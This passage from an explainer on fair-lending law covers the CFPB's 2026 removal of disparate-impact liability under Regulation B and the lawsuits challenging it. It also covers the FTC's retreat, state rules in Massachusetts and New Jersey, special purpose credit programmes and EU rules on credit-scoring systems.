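The test therefore does not require parity from a lender that already predicts as well as it can. A lender with a poor model faces much more legal risk, because it could lose to an applicant who found an equally profitable model with a much smaller gap.

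How much the third step requires depends on how close "about as well" has to be, which Upstart and its monitor never agreed on. If a lender can reject any alternative that costs it money, the step requires almost nothing, while a looser standard makes the lender pay to narrow the gap.

### The 2026 amendment of Regulation B

Regulation B had included this test, under the name "effects test", since 1977. The Bureau published its amendment on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

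The Bureau's main argument concerns the wording of the statute. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying on a phrase that forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable because of race, which refers to the result of an action. The credit statute only forbids a creditor to "discriminate" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics, and the Bureau found nothing in it about results.

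The regulators who wrote the effects test in 1977 relied on congressional committee reports. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. The Bureau considers such reports too weak a basis for adding a kind of liability that the statute does not mention.

The Bureau also argued that a lender worried about disparate-impact liability may start taking race into account when it writes its policies, which is what Congress wanted to prevent. It left open whether this would make such liability unconstitutional, but said that its reading of the law avoids the problem.

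Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics also disputed the Bureau's reading of the statute's wording. The Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, three years before Congress put the same phrase in the credit statute. The statute also requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The Bureau answers that there are degrees of intent.

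The critics' best point comes from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on home loans forbids discrimination in words close to those of the credit statute and, like that statute, has no phrase about results. The Supreme Court still held that it allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau attributes this to an exemption for property appraisers in the same section, which would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. That distinction is arguable, but it gives two nearly identical bans different meanings.

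The two sides also disagree about what lenders would do to avoid liability. The Bureau fears that they would balance approvals by race. Opponents said that the Bureau gave no examples and that the number of loans is not fixed. The five-band example partly supports both sides. Switching to an equally profitable model with a smaller gap need not reduce lending to group A, but the cheapest way to pass a four-fifths test is to refuse applicants from that group.

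The Bureau accepts that some consumers may be refused more often or pay more, but expects other laws to limit the harm. As one consumer group observed, those laws also limit the savings the Bureau expects for lenders.

### What courts may do with the amendment

Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether they will agree with the Bureau. Few appeals courts have decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims. According to the CFPB, two have assumed so and two have found so, with little analysis. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the latter two rulings on other grounds. The other, a 1982 Ninth Circuit decision, is still useful to borrowers in California and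 other western states. Even if a court strikes down the amendment, lenders have some protection because the statute shields those who follow an official rule in good faith.

Two suits seek to overturn the amendment. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two consultancies filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that the Bureau exceeded its authority and ignored required procedures, and that its acting director's appointment was unlawful (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026).

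They may lose for lack of standing before a judge reaches those arguments. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that an organisation must show that the rule interferes directly with its core activities, and that the Alliance lost a 2018 case against the housing department, HUD, on this ground. The consultancies may find standing easier to show, since they sell statistical analysis and software to lenders and could lose customers.

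Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* said the suit widened a continuing legal battle.

### What remains of disparate impact

The amendment matters most for personal loans, car loans and credit cards, because mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) lists HUD, which administers that Act, among the agencies rejecting or retreating from the theory. An agency can stop bringing cases or rewrite its own rules, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute, so private plaintiffs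 can still sue.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many non-bank lenders, took a similar step on 7 August 2026. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency pledged to stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind but to continue pursuing intentional discrimination in credit. It also changed the terms of three earlier settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*.

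The Commission argues that almost every policy affects groups differently, that the business-need defence protects firms poorly, and that only racial balancing keeps them safe. This seems too strong, since the five-band lender could defend its threshold with its own profit figures. The argument is stronger for a lender that cannot measure its profit so exactly, or that settles to avoid the cost of a trial.

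The Commission also criticises the usual methods of testing. Outside home lending, lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so they and their regulators estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Commission calls such methods "dodgy" and also considers the four-fifths rule suspect. Some commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders may keep estimating race to check their own compliance. The Bureau declined to put that in the regulation, so a personal-loan company looking for a fairer model has no clear assurance that regulators approve of its tests.

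States can still act. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact, and that one of its variables, the default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, sets out the association's complaint:

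- A challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically significant.
- In housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The association says that federal law puts this burden on the challenger.
- The safest response is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

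No judge had ruled when Romero wrote. If the association describes the rule correctly, the burden of proof is the most serious of these points for a lender using a complex model. The exhaustive search described earlier can prove that no better linear model exists, but nobody can prove that no better model of any kind exists.

### Special purpose credit programmes

Before the amendment, federal law let lenders set different standards for different groups only through special purpose credit programmes, which could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. A for-profit lender needed a written plan, and its programme had to serve people who probably would not get the credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms.

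The five-band lender could have used such a programme to lend to group B's 0.74 band without changing its decisions for group A. The exception did not permit it to refuse creditworthy applicants in group A.

For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but must have evidence that each participant would have been refused credit because of that characteristic. Commenters objected that this would require a lender to admit it would otherwise break the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau replied that anyone seeking an exception to the ban on discrimination should have to explain why it is necessary.

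It justified the change by arguing that Congress created the exception in 1976 for people shut out of credit, and by saying it had found no evidence of any market where race or sex alone still shuts people out. An applicant at 0.74 is refused because of her repayment estimate, so a programme based on race could not meet this strict standard, whatever the reasons for her low estimate.

Separate exemptions remain for programmes that a law expressly authorises for disadvantaged people and for programmes run by non-profits. Lenders may also favour particular areas or income levels, provided this is not a pretext for discriminating by race. A programme based on area or income would also reach some poor applicants in group A.

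### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes the systems that lenders use to judge creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias.

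The Act requires no particular fairness criterion. It would not have required Amsterdam to adopt parity or the measure the city chose for its welfare model. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Whether they bind lenders today depends on whether that delay became law.

Older EU directives on race and sex set the standard for discrimination. Under them, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This resembles the American test, but treats the search for alternatives as part of the question of necessity. Separate thresholds by sex or ethnicity would usually be direct discrimination. In 2011 the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge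 men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. Governments may allow measures that compensate for past disadvantage, but a lender cannot adopt them on its own authority.

Public agencies are no freer than lenders to use thresholds that differ by race. In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to them directly.

### Acting on the four positions

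| Position | Equal Credit Opportunity Act since July 2026 | Fair Housing Act and state impact laws | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | Easy | Easy if the lender can justify the threshold and no similar model has a smaller gap | Easy if the lender can show that the threshold is necessary |
| Equal approval rates | Hard | Hard, though a large gap still needs a justification | Hard |
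| Equal approval among people who would repay | Hard | Hard, for the same reason | Hard |
| Better data and models first | Optional, with some doubt about testing | Often the best defence | Encouraged by the duty to check for bias |

A US lender can easily apply the same score cutoff to every applicant. But if it finds that applicants with the same score have different chances of repaying depending on their group, it cannot legally correct this by adding race or sex to the model.

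A lender that still wants to narrow the gap has to use measures open to all applicants, which usually cost more than help aimed at one group and narrow the gap less.
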